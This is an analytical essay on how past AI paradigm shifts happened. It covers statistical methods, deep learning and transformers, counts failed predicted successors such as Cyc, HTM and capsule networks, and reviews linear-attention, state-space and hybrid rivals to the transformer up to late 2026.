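Another explanation is that a method wins once there is enough data and computing power for it. This explains well why some decisive wins took so long to arrive. Statistical parsers needed large treebanks, and AlexNet needed ImageNet and graphics processors. This explanation is less helpful for the takeovers that followed, because by then everyone in the field had access to much the same data.

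The threshold explanation is also easy to overuse, because every winning method had enough data and computing power when it won. A threshold explains a win only if the same method lost below it. Deep networks for speech show no clear data threshold. They beat Gaussian mixtures on Bing voice search with only 24 hours of training audio, although they did need faster computers. The transformer beat its recurrent rivals in translation with no more data and less computation.

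A shortage of data is a better explanation for tables. A table with a few thousand rows is too small to teach a network much about tables in general, so TabPFN's developers trained it on artificial tables they generated. According to Prior Labs, the recommended maximum table size rose from 1,000 rows in the first version to 1 million in TabPFN-3, and the newest model has about 220 million weights. A forecaster who tracked only the growth of real datasets would have missed this new way around the shortage.

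Vision is a counterexample. If convolution's success had depended on a shortage of data or computing power, it should have fallen behind in the larger experiments by Smith and colleagues. It still kept up in the largest run, which used about 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips, roughly 275 times as much as the smallest.

### Did established researchers hold deep learning back?

Researchers who have built their careers on a method may be reluctant to give it up. The best example in AI is the perceptron controversy, in which symbolic researchers' authority and funding helped keep neural networks out of favour for about twenty years. But long use doesn't always make a method hard to displace. Speech researchers had relied on Gaussian mixtures for about two decades, and then switched to deep networks in two to three years.

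Bao and colleagues studied the careers of the 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, before and during the rise of deep learning. They followed these researchers' papers at the two conferences until 2022. For each year, they used a language model to compare the meaning of a researcher's new titles and abstracts with that of the earlier ones. The resulting persistence scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 41. A researcher who applied deep networks to a familiar problem would score lower than one who kept both the problem and the old methods.

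NeurIPS and ICML moved towards deep learning. Bao and colleagues picked out the 50 topics most over-represented at ICLR, the deep-learning conference. These topics became steadily more common at NeurIPS and ICML, until they were about equally common at all three.

Researchers adapted more slowly if they published a lot or worked in large teams with familiar colleagues. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about 3.2 points higher. A citation rank ten percentile points higher was associated with an increase of only 0.15 points, so publishing a lot seems to have mattered much more than being well cited. Part of the link between output and persistence could be an artefact, since a larger set of papers may resemble earlier work more closely on average.

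To estimate the effect on citations, the study used a model that can be simplified to

citation rank = β₁P + β₂(P × D) + controls + author effect + year effect

P is persistence, and D is 0 before deep learning took off in 2013 and 1 afterwards. Citation rank runs from 0 to 100 among papers from the same conference and year. The controls cover the researcher's previous results and the number, standing and familiarity of their co-authors. The author effect removes lasting differences between people, so the model mainly compares each researcher's more persistent years with their less persistent ones.

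Before 2013, how closely researchers kept to their earlier work made almost no difference to their citations (β₁ was close to zero). Afterwards, a persistence score ten points higher went with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower (β₂ = −0.177). The same ten-point difference also went with about 0.28 more papers a year.

The citation penalty may be smaller than the regression estimate, which fell by about a fifth when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent researcher in each pair ranked only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This test had less statistical power because it gave each researcher a single label for the whole decade.

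The penalty also came too late to have started the takeover. It was near zero from 2013 to 2015, when deep networks were becoming the majority approach in vision and speech, and then grew until 2022. Researchers who switched early probably did so because of the benchmark results.

The physicist Max Planck reportedly said that science advances one funeral at a time. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this in 2019 by studying what happened to life-science fields after a star scientist died. Outsiders moved in, according to Bao and colleagues' summary of the result. This suggests that powerful incumbents can keep newcomers away, but it doesn't show that a field can change only after they have gone.

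Deep learning took over while most of the leading figures in machine learning were still active. The number of researchers in the cohort who appeared in the yearly data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, but those who left the two conferences tended to be junior researchers with few papers. Researchers' persistence before 2013 didn't predict whether they left. The most productive researchers, who were also the slowest to adapt, mostly stayed.

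Established researchers don't have to leave a field before its paradigm can be displaced, and the speed of the takeovers is further evidence of this. If nobody switches or leaves and every newcomer uses the new method, it becomes the majority approach only when the field has doubled in size. Translation moved from recurrent networks to transformers in about a year, so many people already in the field must have switched. Public benchmarks may be one reason machine learning differs from the life sciences here, since an outsider can win a contest without a leading researcher's approval.

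### Comparing the cases

In the table, "yes" means a factor favoured the challenger. The last column shows whether the old method had dominated for only a few years, a rough measure of how little researchers had invested in it.

| Change | Takeover time | Wide margin on a shared test | Cheap to switch | Better fit with hardware | More data or computing power | Old method recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
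| Speech, rules to statistics | 2–7 years | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| Translation, rules to statistics | 0–2 years | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Parsing, rules to statistics | 2–5 years | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| Neural networks to SVMs | no clear win | no | yes | no | no | partly |
| Vision to deep networks | 1–3 years | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Speech to deep networks | 2–3 years | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
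| Translation to deep networks | about 1 year | yes | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Translation, recurrent networks to transformers | about 1 year | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Vision, convolution to transformers | partial | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tables, trees to deep networks | partial | only since 2025, on small tables | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Sciences, logistic regression to deep networks | partial | no | no | yes | varies | no |

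A wide performance margin over the old method is the only factor present in every takeover of three years or less and absent, until recently, from the partial cases. Ease of switching doesn't explain the pattern, because vision researchers adopted deep networks quickly even though switching took a lot of work, and many later kept convolution when a transformer was easy to try. Hardware doesn't explain it either, since graphics processors didn't help deep networks win on tabular data. Long-established methods can also be replaced quickly, as Gaussian mixtures were.

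We can't tell from these cases how much hardware and data each contributed to the rise of deep networks. In vision, speech and translation, graphics processors and greater computing power arrived together, and both probably helped produce the wide margins. We also can't tell whether a wide margin would have been enough for a fast takeover without a public benchmark, because every fast takeover had both.

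## How often did predicted replacements fail to arrive?

To find out how often predicted takeovers fail to happen, a forecaster has to start from the predictions and check how each one turned out.

### A counting rule

A case enters the count if a named person or organisation publicly claimed that a specified approach would replace the incumbent. Complaints that current methods are inadequate don't qualify unless they name a successor. Few researchers predict a replacement in so many words, so the count marks a claim as implied when they only presented their approach as the better one. Each case then gets one of five outcomes:

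- **Displaced:** the challenger became the majority approach.
- **Absorbed:** users of the incumbent took over the challenger's main idea, and the challenger disappeared as a separate method.
- **Niche:** people still use the challenger, but only for special purposes.
- **Failed:** hardly anyone uses it for what its proponents had in mind.
- **Undecided:** its proponents are still developing it, or it is too new to judge.

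People predict replacements in talks, interviews and grant applications, and nobody keeps a complete list. People tend to remember the winners and the most spectacular failures. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, one of many "automated discovery" programs of the time. AM rediscovered prime numbers, and few people remember the other programs. Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to write down common sense, is remembered partly for going wrong. According to *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a magazine profile of Lenat, Pedro Domingos's book on machine learning mentions Cyc only once, as the most notorious failure in the history of AI.

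The rule also misses winners whose inventors made no large predictions. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reported better translations and plans to try attention on other tasks. It didn't predict the end of recurrent networks, so the rule doesn't count the transformer.

### Two symbolic projects

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, meant to process knowledge rather than data. Programmers would write facts and rules in a language based on logic, such as the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The machine would answer a question by searching for a proof, with many processors trying different rules at once.

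Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and had a staff of around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). In June 1992, as the project was ending, the *New York Times* reported that it had missed many of its goals, that the computer industry had moved in another direction, and that the government was offering the software free to anyone (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The newspaper also credited the project with training hundreds or even thousands of engineers. In Treleaven's view, the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research (*Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*).

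These are real benefits, but neither depends on anyone using the new computers, so the project counts as failed. It also fits the rule poorly, because symbolic methods already dominated AI in 1982 and the project was meant to replace conventional computers.

The two cases are not independent, because Cyc was funded partly out of alarm at the Japanese project. A group of American companies responded to that project by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas, where Lenat started Cyc in 1984.

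*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes a store of about a million hand-written assertions, such as that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Cyc treats each assertion as true by default within a particular context. For example, people can see one another's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. When assertions conflict, the program weighs arguments for and against instead of calculating probabilities. Lenat expected that once the store was large enough, Cyc would be able to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading.

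Lenat called for a "paradigm-breaking effort", and in 1989 he and his colleague Ramanathan Guha had predicted that by about 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc. In 1990 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning for itself by 1995, but in 1995 he moved the date to within the next ten years. In 2001 he thought Cyc would know as much as a typical person by 2007 and everything that humanity knew by 2011.

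MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use after 31 years. Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which estimates that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. Cyc never began to learn on its own as planned, but Lenat's company still sells services based on it, so it belongs in the niche category. Marcus admits in his sympathetic obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, that many people who know of Cyc dismiss it as a failure.

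### Theories of the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, who made his name with the PalmPilot handheld computer, has proposed two successors to mainstream AI. His 2004 book *On Intelligence* argued that neither symbolic AI nor neural networks would produce intelligent machines, and that engineers should copy the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. He co-founded Numenta the following year to do this.

The resulting method, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), learns sequences. Its simulated cells are arranged in columns. Each input activates a small share of the columns, and which cells fire within a column depends on what came before, so the same note activates different cells in two different melodies. Cells that correctly predicted the current input strengthen the connections that led to the prediction. HTM learns through these local adjustments, without backpropagation.

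Numenta used HTM mainly to detect anomalies in streams of data, such as server readings. It stopped developing the main software in 2017 to concentrate on research, and archived the code in September 2023. HTM counts as a failed replacement because Numenta had by then turned to making deep networks, the incumbent, run faster, and now sells those improvements.

Its successor is the Thousand Brains Project, whose founding paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), has "a new paradigm" in its subtitle. Hawkins made the count's clearest claim in the Fast Company article *For Truly Intelligent AI, We Need to Mimic the Brain's Sensorimotor Principles* (2024), where he writes that brain-based AI will replace deep learning as AI's central technology.

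His reason is that brains learn by moving. They predict what they will sense after each movement and correct their models when the prediction is wrong. He says ChatGPT knows only words and can't check them against the world. By then ChatGPT also accepted images and sound, though it still had no body. Hawkins gives no date, and he also writes in the Fast Company essay that the two kinds of AI will coexist, with deep learning still useful for specific tasks such as language. There is therefore no point at which the prediction could be judged to have failed.

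*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested Monty, the project's first program. Monty senses only a small patch of an object at a time. It keeps a list of hypotheses, and each hypothesis is an object, a rotation and a location on that object. After every movement, Monty works out where each hypothesis would now place the sensor, compares the features stored for that point with what it senses, and raises or lowers the evidence for the hypothesis.

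Monty also chooses informative places to look. If its two leading hypotheses are a mug and a soup can, it lines up the stored models and finds the point

i* = argmaxᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

where the xᵢ are points on the mug and the yⱼ are points on the can. This is the point on the mug that lies farthest from any part of the can, which will normally be on the handle. Several copies of the learning module can also look at different parts of the object and pool their evidence, which saves movements.

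In simulation, Monty recognised 98.6 percent of 77 household objects at rotations it had learned. With noise, new rotations and every surface turned the same blue, it recognised 73.1 percent. Leadholm and colleagues report that it learned favourably compared with Vision Transformers given the same 14 rotations of each object. To match Monty's conditions, they trained the transformers without the altered copies of images that deep networks often rely on when examples are scarce. Each test showed one object alone, and Monty could jump its sensor straight to any point, which a robot's arm can't do.

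Monty's outcome is still undecided, and Leadholm and colleagues call the system nascent. The project became an independent nonprofit in January 2025, with an executive director and a team of seven, according to Numenta. Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a review of the first quarter of 2026, reports achievements mostly in building the system: 197 merged code changes, better handling of objects made of parts, and a working prototype of a link to a physics simulator.

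### Challengers from within neural-network research

The rule must also apply to the prediction that deep networks would overtake kernel methods, since a list of only failed predictions would give a failure rate of 100 percent. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun argued in 2007 that kernel methods were fundamentally limited and that AI would need deep architectures. Their argument implied a replacement, which happened in vision and speech within about six years.

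Ten years later Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped bring about that change, proposed a replacement for standard convolutional networks. He had long thought they discard too much information about where the parts of an object are. In the capsule networks he published with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017, a group of neurons called a capsule represents a part by a vector. The vector's direction describes the part's position and orientation. The network rescales the vector's length from s to s²/(1 + s²), so that a length of 3 becomes 0.9, and treats the result as the probability that the part is present. Each part's capsule then predicts the position of the whole object. If the capsules for an eye and a nose predict the same position for a face, the network strengthens their connections to the face capsule.

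The 2017 paper described capsules as fundamentally the better approach, but one that needed many more small insights before it could beat a mature technology. Capsules misclassified only 0.25 percent of MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, their error rate was 10.6 percent, when the best convolutional networks were already below 4 percent. Hinton moved on to other designs, and capsules have not become a standard part of leading vision systems, so they count as a failed replacement.

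Spiking networks imitate the pulses that neurons send. A simple spiking neuron adds up its inputs, leaks a little charge at each step, and fires when it reaches a threshold:

V(t) = λV(t − 1) + input(t)

With λ at 0.9, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.3 per step, the neuron first fires on the fourth step. A neuron needs little energy when it isn't firing, so engineers have built "neuromorphic" chips around spiking neurons. The computer scientist Wolfgang Maass called spiking networks the third generation of neural networks in the title of a 1997 paper, which implies that they would succeed the second. In 2024 Intel announced a neuromorphic system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, but such systems have remained a niche, used mostly for research and low-power sensing.

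Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) date from 2024. An ordinary layer applies a fixed function σ to a weighted sum of its inputs, while a KAN learns a separate curve φ for each connection and adds up the results:

ordinary layer: yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

KAN layer: yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Ziming Liu and his co-authors proposed Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) as promising alternatives to ordinary layers, especially for finding formulas in scientific data, but acknowledged that they usually trained ten times slower. A few months later, another group compared the two at equal size and computation and found that ordinary layers did better on most tasks other than representing formulas. Two years is too short to tell whether KANs will replace ordinary layers.

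Two other well-known proposals don't count as predicted replacements, judging by the papers that introduced them, although somebody else may have made larger claims for them. Neural Turing machines (2014) gave a network an external memory to read from and write to, and learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting. DeepMind's researchers presented them as an extension of neural networks. Bayesian program learning (2015) represented a handwritten character as a small program of pen strokes and could recognise a new character from one example about as well as people can. Brenden Lake and his co-authors aimed to explain human learning, and Lake later argued for combining such ideas with neural networks.

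The third is Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022), which replaces backpropagation with two forward passes. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real data in one pass and weakly to false data in the other. Hinton wrote that the algorithm was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power consumption is not a concern.

### The count

| Challenger | Year of claim | Incumbent | Claim | Outcome |
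|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation computers | 1982 | conventional computers | explicit | failed |
| Cyc | 1989 | software without common sense | explicit | niche |
| Spiking networks | 1997 | standard neural networks | implied | niche |
| Hierarchical temporal memory | 2004 | symbolic AI and neural networks | implied | failed |
| Deep networks | 2007 | kernel methods | implied | displaced |
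| Capsule networks | 2017 | convolutional networks | implied | failed |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | 2024 | ordinary network layers | implied | undecided |
| Thousand Brains Project | 2024 | deep learning | explicit | undecided |

One of the six decided cases ended in displacement. Among the explicit claims, only two are decided and neither succeeded.

None of the cases clearly counts as absorbed, but two could on a generous reading. Guha, who went on to work at Google, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies, have touched most people's lives. Intel describes Numenta's software for speeding up deep learning as the product of two decades of neuroscience research, so part of the work around HTM arguably survives in that software.

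If both cases count as absorbed, and absorption counts as success, the total rises from one in six to three in six. The stricter reading, which counts neither as a success, seems better for forecasting a takeover. The evidence for absorption is open to doubt, because Guha helped to build Cyc, the ideas he lists also have other origins, and Intel's description comes from a page promoting the product. Absorption also leaves the incumbent dominant, so a company that had prepared for HTM to replace deep learning would have been wrong even if every deep network now borrowed something from HTM.

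### Do brain-derived methods have a worse record?

Four of the eight challengers draw closely on the brain: spiking networks, HTM, the Thousand Brains Project and capsules, which Hinton based partly on the small columns of cells in the cortex. Three of these four cases have been decided, and none displaced its incumbent, compared with one of the three decided cases among the other four challengers.

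That one is deep networks, which also have roots in neuroscience. Cardon and colleagues trace them to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model of the neuron, which was meant as a tool for neurophysiology, and to Donald Hebb's 1949 work on how connections between neurons strengthen with use. If deep networks are counted in the brain-derived group, that group's record becomes one in four and the remaining group's becomes none in two.

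Hawkins would object to moving them, because he considers artificial neurons completely different from real ones. In his view, nobody has yet properly tested a faithful copy of the brain's principles. But HTM was meant to follow the neuroscience strictly. At most, the cases suggest that loose borrowing from the brain has succeeded once and closer copying has not succeeded so far. With so few cases, even that difference could be chance.

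### Were the losers short of money, hardware or time?

Supporters of failed challengers often say their method never had the resources it needed. This is plausible for capsules, which ran slowly on chips designed for standard networks, and for the Thousand Brains Project, with its small team. It is much less plausible for the two symbolic projects. The Fifth Generation project had more than $400 million and designed its own hardware, and Cyc had about $200 million over four decades. By comparison, three researchers achieved AlexNet's decisive win with two graphics cards made for games.

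A stronger reason not to write off Numenta's research is that experts wrote off neural networks for decades too. Convolutional networks won the ImageNet contest 23 years after they were first used to read postcodes. Numenta started in 2005, so its research is only 21 years old and could still be in its preparation lag.

Convolutional networks were reading millions of cheques a day within nine years of the first postcode experiment, and they matched SVMs on a public benchmark while they were out of fashion. Neither HTM nor Monty has a comparable record. However, requiring such a record would have wrongly ruled out neural networks in 1975, when nobody could train one with several layers to do anything useful.

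The reply also relies on one famous winner among an unknown number of methods that experts dismissed. Suppose 5 of 100 challengers eventually win, and experts dismiss 4 of those 5 and 90 of the 95 losers. The experts are wrong about most of the winners, but a challenger they dismiss has only a 4 in 94 chance of winning, slightly worse than the 5 in 100 chance for all challengers.

### Winners that experts dismissed

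There are also well-documented cases of researchers dismissing ideas that later succeeded. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about one-layer perceptrons, along with their intuitive judgement that adding layers would be sterile. The same year the linguist Noam Chomsky called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. Speech recognisers were calculating such probabilities within a decade, and language models are built on them.

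When Peter Brown's group at IBM submitted its statistical translation method to a conference in 1988, a reviewer replied that researchers had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science." In 1995, Vladimir Vapnik made a bet against neural networks, which he lost. The count above excludes the bet because he named no successor.

Lenat made both kinds of error in the same article. In 1995, he described his hopes for Cyc and wrote that language understanding and machine learning would probably never scale up without it. One example he gave was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat thought that statistics about words could not resolve such cases. By 2019, a transformer trained on text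 and then on similar puzzles answered about 90 percent of a standard set correctly.

Computer-vision researchers were still sceptical when AlexNet's result was presented in 2012. One researcher told Cardon and colleagues that leading figures at the presentation objected that the method could not work for recognising objects. Somebody asked whether it could cope if the image moved, and LeCun had to answer from the back of the room. When asked how much the winning model differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, he said they were exactly the same. The account is colourful and anonymous, but it fits the earlier neglect of convolutional networks.

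Most of these critics were right about the systems of their time. Single-layer perceptrons were weak, and in 1969 no computer held enough text to estimate the probability of many sentences. But the critics wrongly assumed that more layers, data or computing power would not help. Lenat made the opposite mistake when he expected Cyc to start learning for itself once it was large enough. The critics and Lenat could have checked their assumptions by watching what happened as systems grew. Speech recognisers usually improved as their makers added recordings, whereas Cyc grew from about 1 million assertions to 30 million and still depended on people to teach it.

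## Has anything offered as a successor to the transformer displaced it?

Researchers have been proposing successors to the transformer for years, and none had displaced it by November 2026. But several large language models now combine attention with layers from rival architectures. A public bet that falls due on 1 January 2027 could depend on whether such a hybrid still counts as a transformer.

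### The cost of attention on long inputs

A transformer that is writing a text compares each new token with every earlier one. To avoid repeating work, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer. A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

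A million tokens therefore need about 328 gigabytes of memory, close to the 320 that Dubach gives for a model of this size in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. That would fill four of Nvidia's H100 chips, leaving no room for the model itself. Inputs of this length are no longer unusual, because a model that writes software may have to process a whole project and a record of its own steps at once.

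Dubach also cites a proof that attention's computing time must grow with the square of the input's length, unless a major conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof applies to attention, so most rivals compute something else.

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a memory of fixed size. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update rule for one version, called lightning attention:

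Sₜ = γ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

S is the memory, kₜ and vₜ are the new token's key and value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older entries fade. The model reads the memory by multiplying it by a query. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. codepointer points out in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the work per token is the same at token ten and token one million.

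An LSTM's memory has a fixed size too, but each update passes the old memory through a nonlinear function, so the steps have to run in order. Linear attention avoids this. After three tokens its memory is

S₃ = γ²v₁k₁ᵀ + γv₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

and a chip can compute all three terms at once during training.

State-space layers, which engineers adapted from equations for systems that change over time, are close relatives. They update a memory h by hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and compute the output yₜ = Chₜ. A corresponds to γ, B to the key and C to the query.

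### Looking up a number in a long list

A model with a fixed-size memory gives up exact recall. Suppose a model reads a list of telephone extensions and has to repeat one. To keep the arithmetic small, we assume that each key has two numbers, each extension has one digit, and there is no fading.

Ann has the key (1, 0) and extension 5, and Bob has the key (0, 1) and extension 8. The memory is 5 × (1, 0) + 8 × (0, 1) = (5, 8). Multiplying it by Ann's key gives 5, her extension.

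We now add Cat, whose extension is 3. Only two keys can be at right angles in two dimensions, so Cat's key has to overlap with the others. If it is (0.6, 0.8), the memory becomes (6.8, 10.4). Ann's extension now comes back as 6.8 and Cat's as 12.4.

Attention stores the three entries separately. If the relevance scores are 20 times the overlap between keys, a query for Ann gives scores of 20 for Ann, 0 for Bob and 12 for Cat. Softmax then gives Ann's entry 99.97 percent of the weight, and the answer is 4.999.

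Later forms of linear attention use a better rule for writing to memory. DeltaNet first checks what the memory returns for the new key. For Cat this is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, which is 6.4 too high, so DeltaNet subtracts 6.4 times Cat's key and the memory becomes (1.16, 2.88). Cat's extension now comes back as exactly 3, but Ann's comes back as 1.16. The rule changes which entries become inaccurate, and a model can learn to keep the useful ones accurate, but not all of them once the list is long enough.

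In a real model with 128 numbers per key, some keys must overlap after 128 tokens. The model has many such memories, so its total capacity is larger, but the limit still shows up in practice. In 2024, researchers at Nvidia trained several models with 8 billion weights and asked them for one number from a phone book in the input. A transformer was almost perfect up to the length it had trained on, about 4,000 tokens. Two models built only from state-space layers began to fail around 500 tokens.

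### Candidates that drop attention

In July 2023, researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University introduced RetNet in a paper whose title described it as "a successor to Transformer". They reported that a RetNet with 6.7 billion weights generated text 8.4 times as fast as a transformer on inputs of 8,000 tokens, and that RetNet was more accurate than a transformer above about 2 billion weights. No leading language model has since relied on RetNet alone. A year later, some of the same researchers combined its layers with attention, and lightning attention uses essentially the same fixed fading as RetNet.

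RWKV began as an open-source project by the programmer Bo Peng. Its 2023 paper described models of up to 14 billion weights that performed about as well as transformers of similar size. The project is still active, but the models it has trained from scratch are far smaller than the leading ones.

Mamba attracted the most interest from other researchers. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced it in December 2023 as a state-space model that adjusts, for each token, how much to store and how much to forget. They reported that a version with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size. In a larger test in 2024, Nvidia found that pure Mamba models equalled the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on those that required copying or learning from examples in the input. A hybrid in which only 7 percent of the layers used attention beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points over 12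 standard tasks, which suggests that Mamba's layers are useful but still need some attention layers alongside them.

xLSTM, from 2024, is a revival of the LSTM by a group that includes one of its inventors, Sepp Hochreiter. It adds a table-like memory much like that of linear attention. The group's later claim that xLSTM needs less computation than a transformer rests on loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Few tokens depend on the exact recall of something thousands of tokens earlier, so a model can have a good loss and still do badly with the phone book.

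Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, a model with a much larger fixed memory, in October 2025. Its method, power retention, raises the match between query and key to a power. Squaring the match works like the polynomial kernel of an SVM and is equivalent to comparing much longer lists of features. A key of 128 numbers becomes one of 8,256, and the memory grows from 16,384 entries to about 1.06 million. The larger memory can store far more before entries interfere, but it still has a limit.

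Manifest AI said that training Brumby, its power retention model, took 60 hours and cost about $4,000. But the training started from the weights of Qwen3-14B, a fully trained transformer, so most of Brumby's knowledge came from that model. Brumby did about as well as Qwen3-14B on school mathematics and worse on general knowledge. The experiment is better evidence that a team can convert a transformer cheaply than that power retention would outperform a transformer if both were trained from scratch.

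Text diffusion is a different kind of rival because it changes the order in which a model writes. LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights from February 2025, starts with a passage of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Its developers reported results close to those of a conventional model of the same size. The start-up Inception Labs advertised more than 1,000 tokens a second for its diffusion model, and Google showed an experimental one in May 2025. But the network that fills in the blanks is usually a transformer, so diffusion could replace writing one token at a time without displacing the transformer.

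### Hybrids in large models

A hybrid gives most layers a fixed-size memory and keeps attention in the rest, so the model can still look up exact items. The idea reached large models quickly. *MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presented a large hybrid from the Chinese company MiniMax that relies mainly on lightning attention, and others followed.

| Model | Released | Total weights | Fixed-memory layers per attention layer |
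|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba (AI21 Labs) | March 2024 | 52 billion | 7 |
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 7 |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 80 billion | 3 |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | October 2025 | 48 billion | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | December 2025 | 30 billion | about 4 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 397 billion | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 3 |

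Jamba and Nemotron use Mamba layers, while the others use forms of linear attention. Moonshot claimed that Kimi Linear outperformed full attention in its own comparison, with the same training for both, which would make it more than a way to save money. Moonshot then built K3 on the same design, and at its release K3 scored just behind the best closed models on many benchmarks. A hybrid can therefore compete very near the frontier, though K3's scores don't show that its linear layers made it better.

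Replacing three of every four attention layers cuts the store of keys and values by about 75 percent, from 328 gigabytes to 82 in the earlier example, but the remaining quarter still grows with every token. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot kept the 69 linear layers in K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, and changed the other 24 from full to sparse attention. In each of these 24, a small indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, and the layer attends only to them. The other tokens stay in storage and can be selected at the next step, so exact recall remains possible if the indexer selects the right ones.

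### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax went the other way in October 2025 with M2, a model that had full attention in all 62 layers. So many people asked why that Haohai Sun, the company's head of pre-training, explained the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

Sun's main difficulty was measurement. The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, and its weakness in multi-step reasoning became obvious only at larger scale. MiniMax then devised substitute tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses they missed. Harder tasks also require far more computation to distinguish a real difference from chance.

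Linear attention also had software problems. It was more sensitive to rounding than full attention, which made it harder to run with the low-precision numbers that make serving cheap. Companies also save and reuse results for text that many requests share, such as a project's files, and they speed up generation by drafting several tokens and checking them together. Both techniques were well developed for full attention but needed new work for linear attention. Sun thought these problems were solvable.

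MiniMax published figures for another cheap substitute, sliding-window attention, in which a layer sees only the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares M2's design with a hybrid of full and sliding-window layers:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
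| Translation into English, learned from the input | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The first four rows come from before fine-tuning and the last three from after it. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* calls the result more nuanced than a simple win for full attention, and the tests on short inputs support that. Most of the drop in performance appeared on long inputs, which are the only reason to want a method that needs less compute.

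These numbers are weak evidence against hybrids in general. MiniMax had converted a model that began training with full attention, and Sun's own analysis was that the layers' retrieval patterns form early and hardly change afterwards. Xiaomi trained its hybrid with sliding windows from the start. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a small addition that lets a token attend to almost nothing when nothing nearby is relevant brought the hybrid level with full attention or slightly ahead. Sun had said that this addition was not the issue in MiniMax's case, so the difference in training more likely explains the different results. MiniMax also gives no comparable table for lightning attention, the method it had actually abandoned.

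Its decision still mattered. Torsten Scholak, whose team was betting on hybrids, wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that he had wondered whether he was about to waste a lot of computing power on a dead end.

The return to full attention lasted about eight months. MiniMax's M3, from June 2026, has sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). The model scores blocks of earlier text for relevance and applies ordinary attention to the highest-scoring ones. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in a model with 109 billion weights, this method reduced attention computation by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens, preserving most benchmark results but with some loss in finding information in long texts. The scoring step still processes every earlier token, so computation still grows with length, but much more slowly.

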